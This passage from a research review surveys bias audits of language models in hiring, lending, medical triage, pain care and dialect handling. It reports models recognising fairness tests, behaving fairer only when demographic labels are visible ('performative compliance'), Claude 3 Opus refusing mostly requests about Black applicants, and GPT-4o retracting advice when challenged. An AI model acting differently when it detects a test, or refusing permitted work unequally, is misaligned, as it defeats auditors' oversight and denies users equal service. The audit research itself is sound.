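The full study included 40,726 requests. Its main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women with men, in every field and format, for a total of 36 comparisons. Even if names had no effect, about two of the 36 would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

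The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, and their acceptance rate was 0.2 percentage points lower. In the rankings, the two groups placed almost equally.

### Models that recognise a test

Rankings are difficult to test because four copies of one résumé under four names look like an experiment. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such a request and asked what it was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The models also ranked all four applicants equally every time.

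The ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied every set of four applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and labelled those sets fairness tests just as often. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so a tie was a reasonable answer. These sets can't show whether a model would favour one group when it has to choose.

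The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised sets, which mixed stronger and weaker applications. Across the experiment, names from each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When models answered in their own words, they identified only 2 percent of these sets as fairness tests.

The wording of that question also affected the results. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised sets, but also for 74 percent of similar sets in which all four names came from the same group, so there was no bias to test. Much of the apparent recognition probably came from listing the answer among the options.

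### List position and unequal applications

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

Other models favour applicants who come later. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four models to choose the stronger of two résumés. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first, so the order could outweigh the qualifications. An employer could run each comparison in both orders and send the case to a person if the answer changes.

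Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly produced a false finding. They reworded the instructions for a smaller set of applications, and under one version Black applicants averaged a rating of 3.01 and white applicants 3.43. But the researchers had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 and 3.39. When the researchers redistributed the names evenly, the apparent penalty disappeared.

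### What the null result rules out

A study can find no difference because none exists or because the study is too small or imprecise to detect one. To check what size of gap they could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and tried to measure them. They measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

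The next table gives the smallest gap that each part of the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting. The last column shows whether the results rule out a gap between Black and white applicants as large as the largest one in Lukk's study for the same format (0.090 rating points or 0.067 positions).

| Field and format | Smallest gap likely to be detected | Excludes a gap as large as Lukk's? |
|---|---|---|
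| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | Yes |
| Lending, rating | 0.042 points | Yes |
| Triage, rating | 0.026 points | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking | 0.074 positions | Yes |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 positions | No |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 positions | No |

The hiring ranking results rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, equivalent to a Black applicant dropping one place in about one list out of 20. To get this precision, the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing their first result, and they report that extension separately. In lending and triage, the study could have missed a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's.

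The test of yes-or-no hiring decisions could detect a gap as small as about half a percentage point. Averaged over the five models, the results are consistent with an advantage to Black names of at most about 0.2 points, far less than several of the gaps Gao and colleagues found. The five models included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test.

The number of profiles may help explain the difference. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the applicant is close to the model's cut-off. There may have been few such profiles among the 12 used for hiring, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of different applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran also averaged their results over five models, which could hide a gap in one of them. Names are a weak signal of race, so the study doesn't rule out bias in response to dialect or other indirect cues.

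### The wording of the job advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied both the job advert and the applicant. They tested six small *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model acted as a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. One version of each advert promised equal opportunity and welcomed applicants from underrepresented groups. The other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for excluding people.

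| Advert | White | Black | Asian American | Hispanic American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive wording | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.38 |
| "Cultural fit" wording | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.69 | 6.41 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the "cultural fit" wording as penalising non-white candidates, since their scores fell further than white candidates' did. The inclusive adverts had given non-white candidates an advantage of more than a point. The "cultural fit" wording removed most of it, but their average scores were still no lower than those of white candidates. The exception was Mistral's model, which scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones with that wording.

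Sex gaps also depended on the advert's wording. Women scored slightly lower than men (6.72 against 6.85) for adverts with words such as "competitive", and higher (7.53 against 7.11) for adverts with words such as "collaborative". An audit that used only one kind of advert could therefore find a gap favouring either sex, depending on which kind it used.

These gaps are probably larger than an employer would see. The models received the candidate's race or sex but nothing about education or experience, so they had little else to base a score on.

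### Whether the models notice qualifications

A model can treat names equally because its output depends little on anything in the application. Roy and colleagues tested whether four open-weight models respond to qualifications. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement and then removed the evidence for three required qualifications.

When the models scored résumés from 0 to 100, the weaker résumé received a lower average score for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Shortlisting decisions were much less sensitive to the difference. One model shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for 12 of the jobs, but another did so for only two. In one case, a software engineer's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time.

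A model that gives the same yes-or-no answer for two names provides only weak evidence of fairness unless its answer changes when qualifications change. Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings are more informative because a rating can change even when a yes-or-no answer would not.

Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no overall difference in scores or shortlisting, but individual pairs sometimes differed widely. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" a score of 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same résumé, while other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't establish bias against a group, but an applicant who lost 23 points because of her surname could still reasonably object.

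### Mortgage applications with race stated

The largest penalties for Black applicants appear in lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) started with 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining a credit score of 640, 715 or 790 with a statement that the applicant was Black or white, for a total of 6,000. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

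In follow-up tests, the researchers replaced the applicant's race with a typically Black or white name, or with a city that has a large or small Black population. They also repeated the main test with an instruction to "use no bias". The August 2025 version of the paper reports these gaps between otherwise identical applications.

| Signal in the application | Approval rate for Black applicants | Interest rate for Black applicants |
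|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | No clear gap | 0.06 points higher |
| Race stated, with "use no bias" | No clear gap | 0.14 points higher |

Bowen and colleagues expressed the gap in credit-score points. Raising an applicant's score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. The penalty for being Black was 8.5 percentage points, about twice as large, so it reduced an applicant's chances of approval as much as a drop of about 120 points in credit score.

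The penalty for Black applicants was larger when they were riskier borrowers. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a white borrower with the same finances.

The researchers also tested seven other models available in April 2024. Averaged across models, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher to be approved at the same rate as white applicants, but the gap varied greatly by model. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black ones, while GPT-4 approved 87 percent of each. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

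Claude 3 Opus answered only 74 percent of requests when the application said the applicant was Black, compared with nearly all requests about white applicants. Some of its refusals included the explanation that race shouldn't affect a lending decision, but refusing mainly requests about Black applicants is itself unequal treatment.

To see whether differences in risk could justify the penalty, Bowen and colleagues looked at 1,000 real loans with known credit scores and payment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often. When given the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo still recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes. However, the comparison of payment records is imprecise and is consistent with Black borrowers falling behind anywhere from 7 percentage points less often to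 9 points more often than white borrowers. It also covers only people whom lenders had approved.

### Whether an instruction can fix it

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap and reduced its interest-rate gap by about 60 percent. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law reduced the approval gap by about 70 percent and the interest-rate gap by about 30 percent.

Instructions to be fair don't work reliably across models. Gerszberg and colleagues told hiring models to evaluate everyone fairly and uphold company values of diversity, equity and inclusion, but this did not consistently reduce the differences in how the models treated women and men.

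In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) suspect that instructions hide bias without removing it. They found racial gaps in lending decisions by several open-weight models from mid-2024, then adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the influence of race. This reduced the gaps by a third on average and by 70 percent at most.

An applicant who gets a fair decision may not care whether the bias is gone or just hidden, but the lender should, because a hidden bias could return when someone rewrites the prompt. Either way, the lender would have to repeat the matched-pair test after every change to the model or its instructions.

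### Why the lending results conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran found no comparable penalty in their lending test. Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Bowen and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran, lending |
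|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight available in April 2024 | Five current in 2026 |
| Signal of race | Race stated in the main test | Names only |
| Applications | 1,000 real mortgage applications | 12 invented consumer credit files |
| Answers | Approval and an interest rate | Approval, a rating or a ranking |
| Share approved | 91% by GPT-4 Turbo | 56% |

Much of the difference comes from how the application signalled race. When Bowen and colleagues used names, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, the approval gap shrank from 8.5 points to 1.3. US lenders may not consider race in loan decisions, so the smaller gap is closer to what an applicant might face from a model that sees her name.

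Some of the remaining difference in results may come from whether a test asks for an interest rate as well as an approval decision. All eight of the earlier models charged Black applicants more, but only five clearly approved them less often. Cook and Kazinnik found that, among applicants with low credit scores, one Mistral model was more likely to approve Black applicants than white ones but gave the Black applicants higher interest rates. Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask for an interest rate, so their test could have missed higher rates for Black applicants.

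Riskier loans are a less likely explanation. Bowen and colleagues found the largest penalty for weak applications, but the models in the later study approved only 56 percent of applications, which suggests that many of those were weak too.

Newer models may also treat names more equally, as they did in hiring. GPT-3.5 Turbo disadvantaged Black applicants in both hiring and lending. But a model's age can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear racial gap when Gao and colleagues gave it names in job applications, while Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, released at about the same time, approved fewer mortgages when the application listed the borrower as Black.

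Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the 1,000 mortgage applications to current models twice, once with race stated and once with names as the only signal of race, and asking for an interest rate each time. If the penalty disappeared in both versions, newer models would be the likely reason. If it remained only when race was stated, the 2026 result would be better evidence that names are a weak signal than that the models have improved.

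## Language models in medicine and care

Matched-pair tests are harder to interpret in medicine than in hiring, because a patient's background sometimes matters to her care. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient with pneumonia in hospital but send home a patient with the same symptoms who has a warm flat. A test that changes only the patient's background can show that this affects a language model's output, but someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether the difference is appropriate.

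### A thousand emergency cases in 32 versions

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical details but different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones.

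*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review covering the study, reports that the models also more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

Accounts differ on what that last figure compares. The review compares the model's rate with the rate for other groups, while TechTarget, which interviewed one of the authors, compares it with what was clinically indicated. If doctors would refer five of every 100 gay patients and a model refers 30 of every 100 patients, gay or straight, it refers gay patients six times as often as it should but no more often than straight patients.

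An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of how large the shifts were. It used 500 cases and 23 backgrounds, plus a version of each case with no background. The table shows how far a background moved each model's answers on average, in either direction, on a 100-point scale.

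| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| How much testing does the patient need? | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Should the patient go home or be admitted? | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2 | 25.0 |

The effects in the first three rows are small and may be overstated. The average size of shifts, regardless of direction, is above zero even when backgrounds make no difference, because the answers vary by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a shift of 25 points.

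### Which differences could be justified

The income gap in scans is the hardest to defend, since a patient's salary is weak evidence of whether a scan would find anything. The gap in hospital admissions is less clear-cut. In the 2024 version, the models were more likely to recommend admitting homeless patients, which Omar and colleagues thought might mean that the models associated homelessness too closely with severe illness. But a doctor might also admit a homeless patient because the patient has nowhere to recover.

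Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, so some extra mental health assessments could be reasonable. But if depression were twice as common in one group, that might justify twice as many assessments, not six times as many.

Two physicians reviewed cases in which at least five of the nine models had recommended an assessment only after the researchers added a background. They found no clinical reason for the assessments. In one case, a 45-year-old had a back injury from lifting a heavy box. The models recommended an assessment when the patient was gay, bisexual or transgender, but also when heterosexual. The same thing happened in four of the five cases the paper describes. Doctors don't usually record sexuality for a back injury, so the models may have treated any mention of it as relevant.

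The researchers also challenged GPT-4o on 40 of its mental health recommendations, and it withdrew 24. That is weak evidence that those recommendations were biased, because language models often retract answers when challenged. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences found in the 2025 study did not match what doctors would recommend, and that prompting reduced bias in 67 percent of GPT-4o's cases.

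### Pain ratings for identical patients

Doctors have long treated pain unequally. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

The researchers tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in the model or in settings such as whether step-by-step reasoning was on. The models assessed six cases prepared by the researchers, and most also assessed 50 written by a clinician. Each patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some versions of the cases stated this directly, and others gave only the patient's name. The researchers compared each group with white men.

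A pilot showed that such a test can easily miss a bias. Its cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated that score in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. The researchers then replaced the score with a description of how the patient behaved.

None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For pain ratings, the data also ruled out any difference larger than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the clinician's 50 cases, they ruled out a difference larger than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons.

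The results for opioids are much less precise. With the six prepared cases, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the first four models tested recommended a strong opioid. With the 50 cases, they ruled out a gap of more than 10 points in 229 of 238 comparisons of how often a model offered an opioid. A 10-point gap would still mean that 100 of every 1,000 patients went without a drug that others received. The cases may also have been too clear-cut to reveal a bias in borderline decisions, since about half the configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time.

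Six differences passed a less strict correction applied to each configuration separately, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but mainly because it gave lower ratings to one of the two white men, "Greg Baker". It rated the other, "Todd Walsh", much like everyone else. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have reported a bias against white men. They did not register their analysis in advance, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results.

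The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. Across the 50 cases, Gemma 3 chose the higher dose for white male patients in 6 percent of its answers, while a small Llama model chose it for the same patients in 93 percent. Changing the patient's race or sex always moved the rate by less than 10 points. The same version of Gemma 3 chose the higher dose about 25 points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer.

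These differences between the models could produce a racial disparity. If a hospital with mostly Black patients used one model and a hospital with mostly white patients used the other, the two groups would receive very different doses, even though each model treated all its own patients alike.

### The noise floor

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor for medical decisions, which is how often a model's answer changes when the same case is rerun unchanged. They ran 16 invented cases through a model ten times each and compared the runs in pairs. The decision differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given no criteria. Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5 to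 23.7 percent.

Suppose a model decides whether each of 1,000 patients needs a scan, and 9 percent of its answers change when it is rerun on the same cases. A researcher changes every patient's race from white to Black, and 100 answers change. She should expect about 90 changes even if race has no effect. If every case is equally unstable, she would see at least 100 by chance about one time in seven.

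But the result doesn't show that the model is fair either. Bellibatlu and colleagues give a formula for yes-or-no decisions:

share of answers that change = average noise floor + (difference in probability)²

The noise floor here is the average for the two versions of the patient. Because the formula squares the difference between their rates, a large bias can barely show up. For example, if the model never orders a scan for a white patient but orders one for an identical Black patient in 10 percent of runs, rerunning it changes none of the answers for white patients and 18 percent of those for Black patients (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The average noise floor is therefore 9 percent. Changing the patients' race changes 10 percent of answers, only one percentage point above the floor, even though Black patients get 100 scans per 1,000 and white patients get none.

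The researcher can tell the two situations apart by comparing discordant pairs, as in the hiring tests. If race has no effect, about half of the 100 changes will add a scan for the Black patient, but in the second situation all 100 will. With enough cases, this check needs only one run of each version.

Audits that report only how many answers changed are therefore hard to interpret. In an earlier study of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that switching a patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers, depending on the model. The lower figure would mean little for a model with a noise floor of 9 percent. The higher figure is well above any overall floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, though they tested different models on different cases.

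Researchers can reduce the noise but not always remove it. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Three of the four models they ran on their own computer then gave the same decisions every time, but a model they used through an online service still changed some of its answers. Taking the majority decision from five runs of their main model removed 39 percent of its noise.

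### Why the two large studies disagree

Noise can't explain the shifts in the Mount Sinai study, because random changes would mostly cancel out over 1,000 cases. The study differs from Young and Matthews' in several other ways.

| | Mount Sinai | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | Race, income, housing, sexuality and gender identity, among others | Race and sex |
| Cases | 1,000 emergency cases | 56 pain cases |
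| Decisions | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental health assessment | Pain rating, opioid, dose |
| Answers | More than 1.7 million | 58,080 |
| When the work appeared | April 2025 | November 2026 |

Omar's results probably differ from Young and Matthews' mostly because the two teams tested different patient backgrounds. The largest shifts in Omar's work involved housing, sexuality and gender identity, none of which Young and Matthews tested. Their results on race are fairly close. In the 2024 version of Omar's study, being Black raised a patient's urgency score by less than 2 points out of 100. Young and Matthews' 50 cases were too few to detect a gap that small in opioid decisions, and the few differences they found also favoured Black patients.

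The results also depend on what the model is asked to decide. A description of someone pacing and grimacing gives a model plenty to base a pain rating on, and case details explained 79 to 99 percent of the variation in ratings on the clinician's cases. A case about a sore back contains almost nothing relevant to a mental health assessment, so the patient's background may be the only clue. As in hiring tests, the answer format could also have affected the results.

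Newer models may be less biased, but that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 and an early version of Google's Gemini already gave opioid advice that didn't differ by race or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. That study used only 40 real cases, so it could have missed small differences.

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions about 1,000 patients with acute pain, half of whom had cancer, in 34 versions each. The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports that the models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, while rating the same patients as more likely to become addicted. Low-income and unemployed patients also received higher risk ratings, but fewer opioids. Young and Matthews also studied pain, and the contrast between the two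 studies suggests that the number of cases and the choice of backgrounds affect the results. Measuring how much the models have improved would require running current ones on Omar's original cases.

### Homelessness, psychiatric history and race in triage

Triage is the decision about which emergency patients to see first. In a 2026 study that Young and Matthews summarise, Philip Jarrett and colleagues used what had happened to patients to judge whether changes in their triage priority were harmful. Mentioning homelessness, a psychiatric history, substance use, age or frequent earlier visits led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

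Their method deals with the objection that some of these facts are medically relevant. A history of drug use can change which illnesses a doctor should suspect, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily biased, but it is still a mistake for the model to move a seriously ill patient down the queue because of that history. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, also in 2026, found that a single sentence of stigmatising language in a patient's notes made models recommend less aggressive treatment.

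Gastroenterology shows a similar pattern. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive complaints. Compared with patients with no stated background, the odds of a mental health referral were 49 percent higher for low-income patients and 63 percent higher for Black homeless patients. If a model would refer 20 percent of patients with no stated background, it would refer about 27 percent of low-income patients and 29 percent of Black homeless patients. Homeless patients of every race were more likely to get a referral, which suggests that housing mattered more than race.

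The evidence on income and insurance is less consistent. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of Chinese models, found that ratings varied with insurance for 7 of 22 statements, with income for 6 and with ethnicity for 4. Jarrett and colleagues found no harmful effect of insurance.

Race clearly affected triage decisions in some older models. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took 205 real emergency records, dropped the most incomplete, and made a version of each remaining record for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then assigned each version a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Race significantly affected the answers of five models. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for the same symptoms. White men had the lowest priority,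 or tied for it, in three of the seven models.

Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected these models. When they told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 levels. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race or sex. The study appeared in June 2026, but all seven models date from early 2025 or before.

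Homelessness and psychiatric history therefore seem to be a greater concern in triage now than race stated alone, although few studies have tested them against patients' outcomes. A model that ignores race can still disadvantage one racial group, as the hospital cost score did. Suppose 6 percent of a hospital's Black patients and 2 percent of its white patients are homeless, and a model wrongly lowers the priority of every homeless patient. It would harm Black patients at three times the rate of white patients, and a test that changed only race would not detect the disparity.

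### Care notes and transcripts

In most of these tests, researchers ask a model for a decision, but health and care workers also use language models for paperwork. A biased summary could affect a decision that a person makes later.

In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used real care records for 617 older people from a London council. He made a copy of each record with the person's gender changed and asked several models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often and more directly, and tended to play down women's needs. From one pair of records, identical except for gender, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences.

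English councils provide care according to need, so a woman whose summary understates her difficulties could receive less care. Rickman did not test whether the summaries would change social workers' decisions. Given the difference between Gemma and Llama 3, a council could avoid much of the problem by testing models before choosing one.

Clinics increasingly use speech recognition to turn conversations with patients into notes. Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented whole phrases in 1.7 percent of the recorded segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from other speakers. Nearly 40 percent of the invented phrases were potentially harmful, for instance because they added violence or false personal details.

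The recordings came from research interviews, not medical appointments, and the researchers tested Whisper in 2023, so the rates may not apply to clinics today. But the Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and other health workers were using a medical transcription tool based on Whisper. It also reported that the tool deleted the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in her notes could not have checked it against the recording.

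Some biases appear only when the user's question is itself biased. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o questions with a prejudice built in. One question assumed that pain is a natural part of ageing and asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists. Reviewers found bias in about a third of the answers. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions, since these were designed to provoke bias.

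### Effects on patients

None of these bias tests followed patients to see whether a model's advice changed their health. Mount Sinai said in 2025 that Omar's team planned to try models in hospitals to measure their effect. Bleuze reviewed work from 2019 to 2024 in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* and also noted a lack of studies that check whether the models' predictions are clinically useful.

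Researchers have begun to measure the overall effect of language models on care. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had a language model checking their work with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the model. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

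The main results compared clinicians with and without the model, not different groups of patients. A model could reduce errors overall while helping some patients much less than others. To detect that, researchers would have to report errors and recovery separately for groups such as homeless patients or people with a psychiatric history, and include enough patients from each group to measure a difference.

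## Whether tests of language models predict what they do in use

Chatbot users can reveal which groups they belong to by saying so, through their name or dialect, or through clues in earlier conversations. A matched-pair test usually relies on only one of these signals, and most of the hiring tests used names. Recent work shows that choosing a different signal can reverse a test's conclusion about the same model.

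### One group, four signals

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice. The imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or sex.

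They signalled race in four ways, one of which was dialect, and signalled sex in the other three. They also asked the models to guess each user's race. The table shows how often two of the models recognised that a user was Black.

| Signal | What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | A stored note that the user is Black | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Name | A stored note giving a name such as Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% |
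| Dialect | The question in African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | A real chat between a Black user and a chatbot | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Three models and three kinds of advice made nine combinations to check for bias. In eight of them, at least two signals produced clearly opposite results about whether the model favoured Black or white users. The same was true of men and women. Two auditors could test the same model without error and still disagree, one using names and finding that it slightly favours Black users, the other using dialect and finding the reverse.

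An auditor who used only one signal of a user's race or sex would have disagreed with the majority of signals 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for sex. The majority isn't necessarily right, and the results for dialect and earlier conversations, which are closer to how people reveal themselves in practice, differed from it most often. With names and earlier conversations, though, the average gaps between Black and white users were mostly close to zero.

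Part of the explanation is that each signal changes more than the user's apparent race. Rewriting a question in dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds a topic and a lot of text. OLMo 2, the third model, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two. Its results were 4 and 8 percent higher for dialect users on two kinds of advice and 8 percent lower on the third. Worse advice harms a dialect user even if the model hasn't linked her to a race.

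### Dialect on older and newer models

The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They measured which adjectives, jobs and court judgments the models associated with the writer of each version.

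The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs and with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English.

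When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved the models' descriptions of the group but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, object that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. The people who wrote the standard versions also fixed punctuation, spelled out abbreviations and often removed swearing. In over 10 percent of pairs, the original contained more swear words. A model might judge a writer harshly for swearing in any dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found much the same pattern with unpaired tweets that nobody had translated, which partly answers the objection.

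The objection applies more strongly to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues used the same pairs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-era model to rate tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Tidier punctuation alone could have produced some of that difference.

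The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking candidates. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by about half on average, although other versions of Llama showed no consistent increase. Naming the dialect often widened the gaps in these comparisons further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding, but both results may be right, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, not a dialect.

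*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the method to Nigerian English and housing. Across ten open-weight models, the word "corrupt" was 68 percent more probable when a prospective tenant's statement was in Nigerian Pidgin than when the same statement was in standard American English. The models mostly gave formal Nigerian English fewer negative adjectives than standard American English, so Nigerian identity alone doesn't explain the result.

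The average effects were small, only modestly larger than the effect of swapping "likes red" for "likes blue". For a potential roommate, Pidgin raised the probabilities of both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like poor handling of unfamiliar text than a stereotype. The study measured probabilities of words, not decisions about tenants. In the Chilean surname study, such associations often had little effect on applicants' scores.

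Writing in dialect can also help users in some ways. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight models refused more requests when a user said he was Black, but rarely refused requests written in dialect. Users who wrote in dialect got more direct answers, but also more negative content on sensitive subjects. Dialect bias therefore persists in newer models, but whether it helps or hurts a user depends on the task.

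### Identity hidden in a puzzle

Models often recognise an obvious fairness test, as Vohra and Ravikiran found with rankings of identical applications. So a model might be more careful in a test than in ordinary use. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov looked for this in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) by hiding people's race and sex in logic puzzles.

Researchers gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas. In each, one option was better for the person described. One version listed the race and sex of four people, A, B, C and D, who might be that person. Another gave clues, such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", from which the model had to work out the same facts. The researchers then asked the models what to do if the person was A, B, C or D.

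Shafiei and colleagues began with decisions that favoured the person when the model knew nothing about anyone's identity. Adding demographic labels turned about 10 percent of these decisions against the person, and hiding the same facts in a puzzle turned about 15 percent. Changes in the person's favour became only slightly more common. They conclude that models have learned to treat people fairly when a demographic label is present, a behaviour they call "performative compliance".

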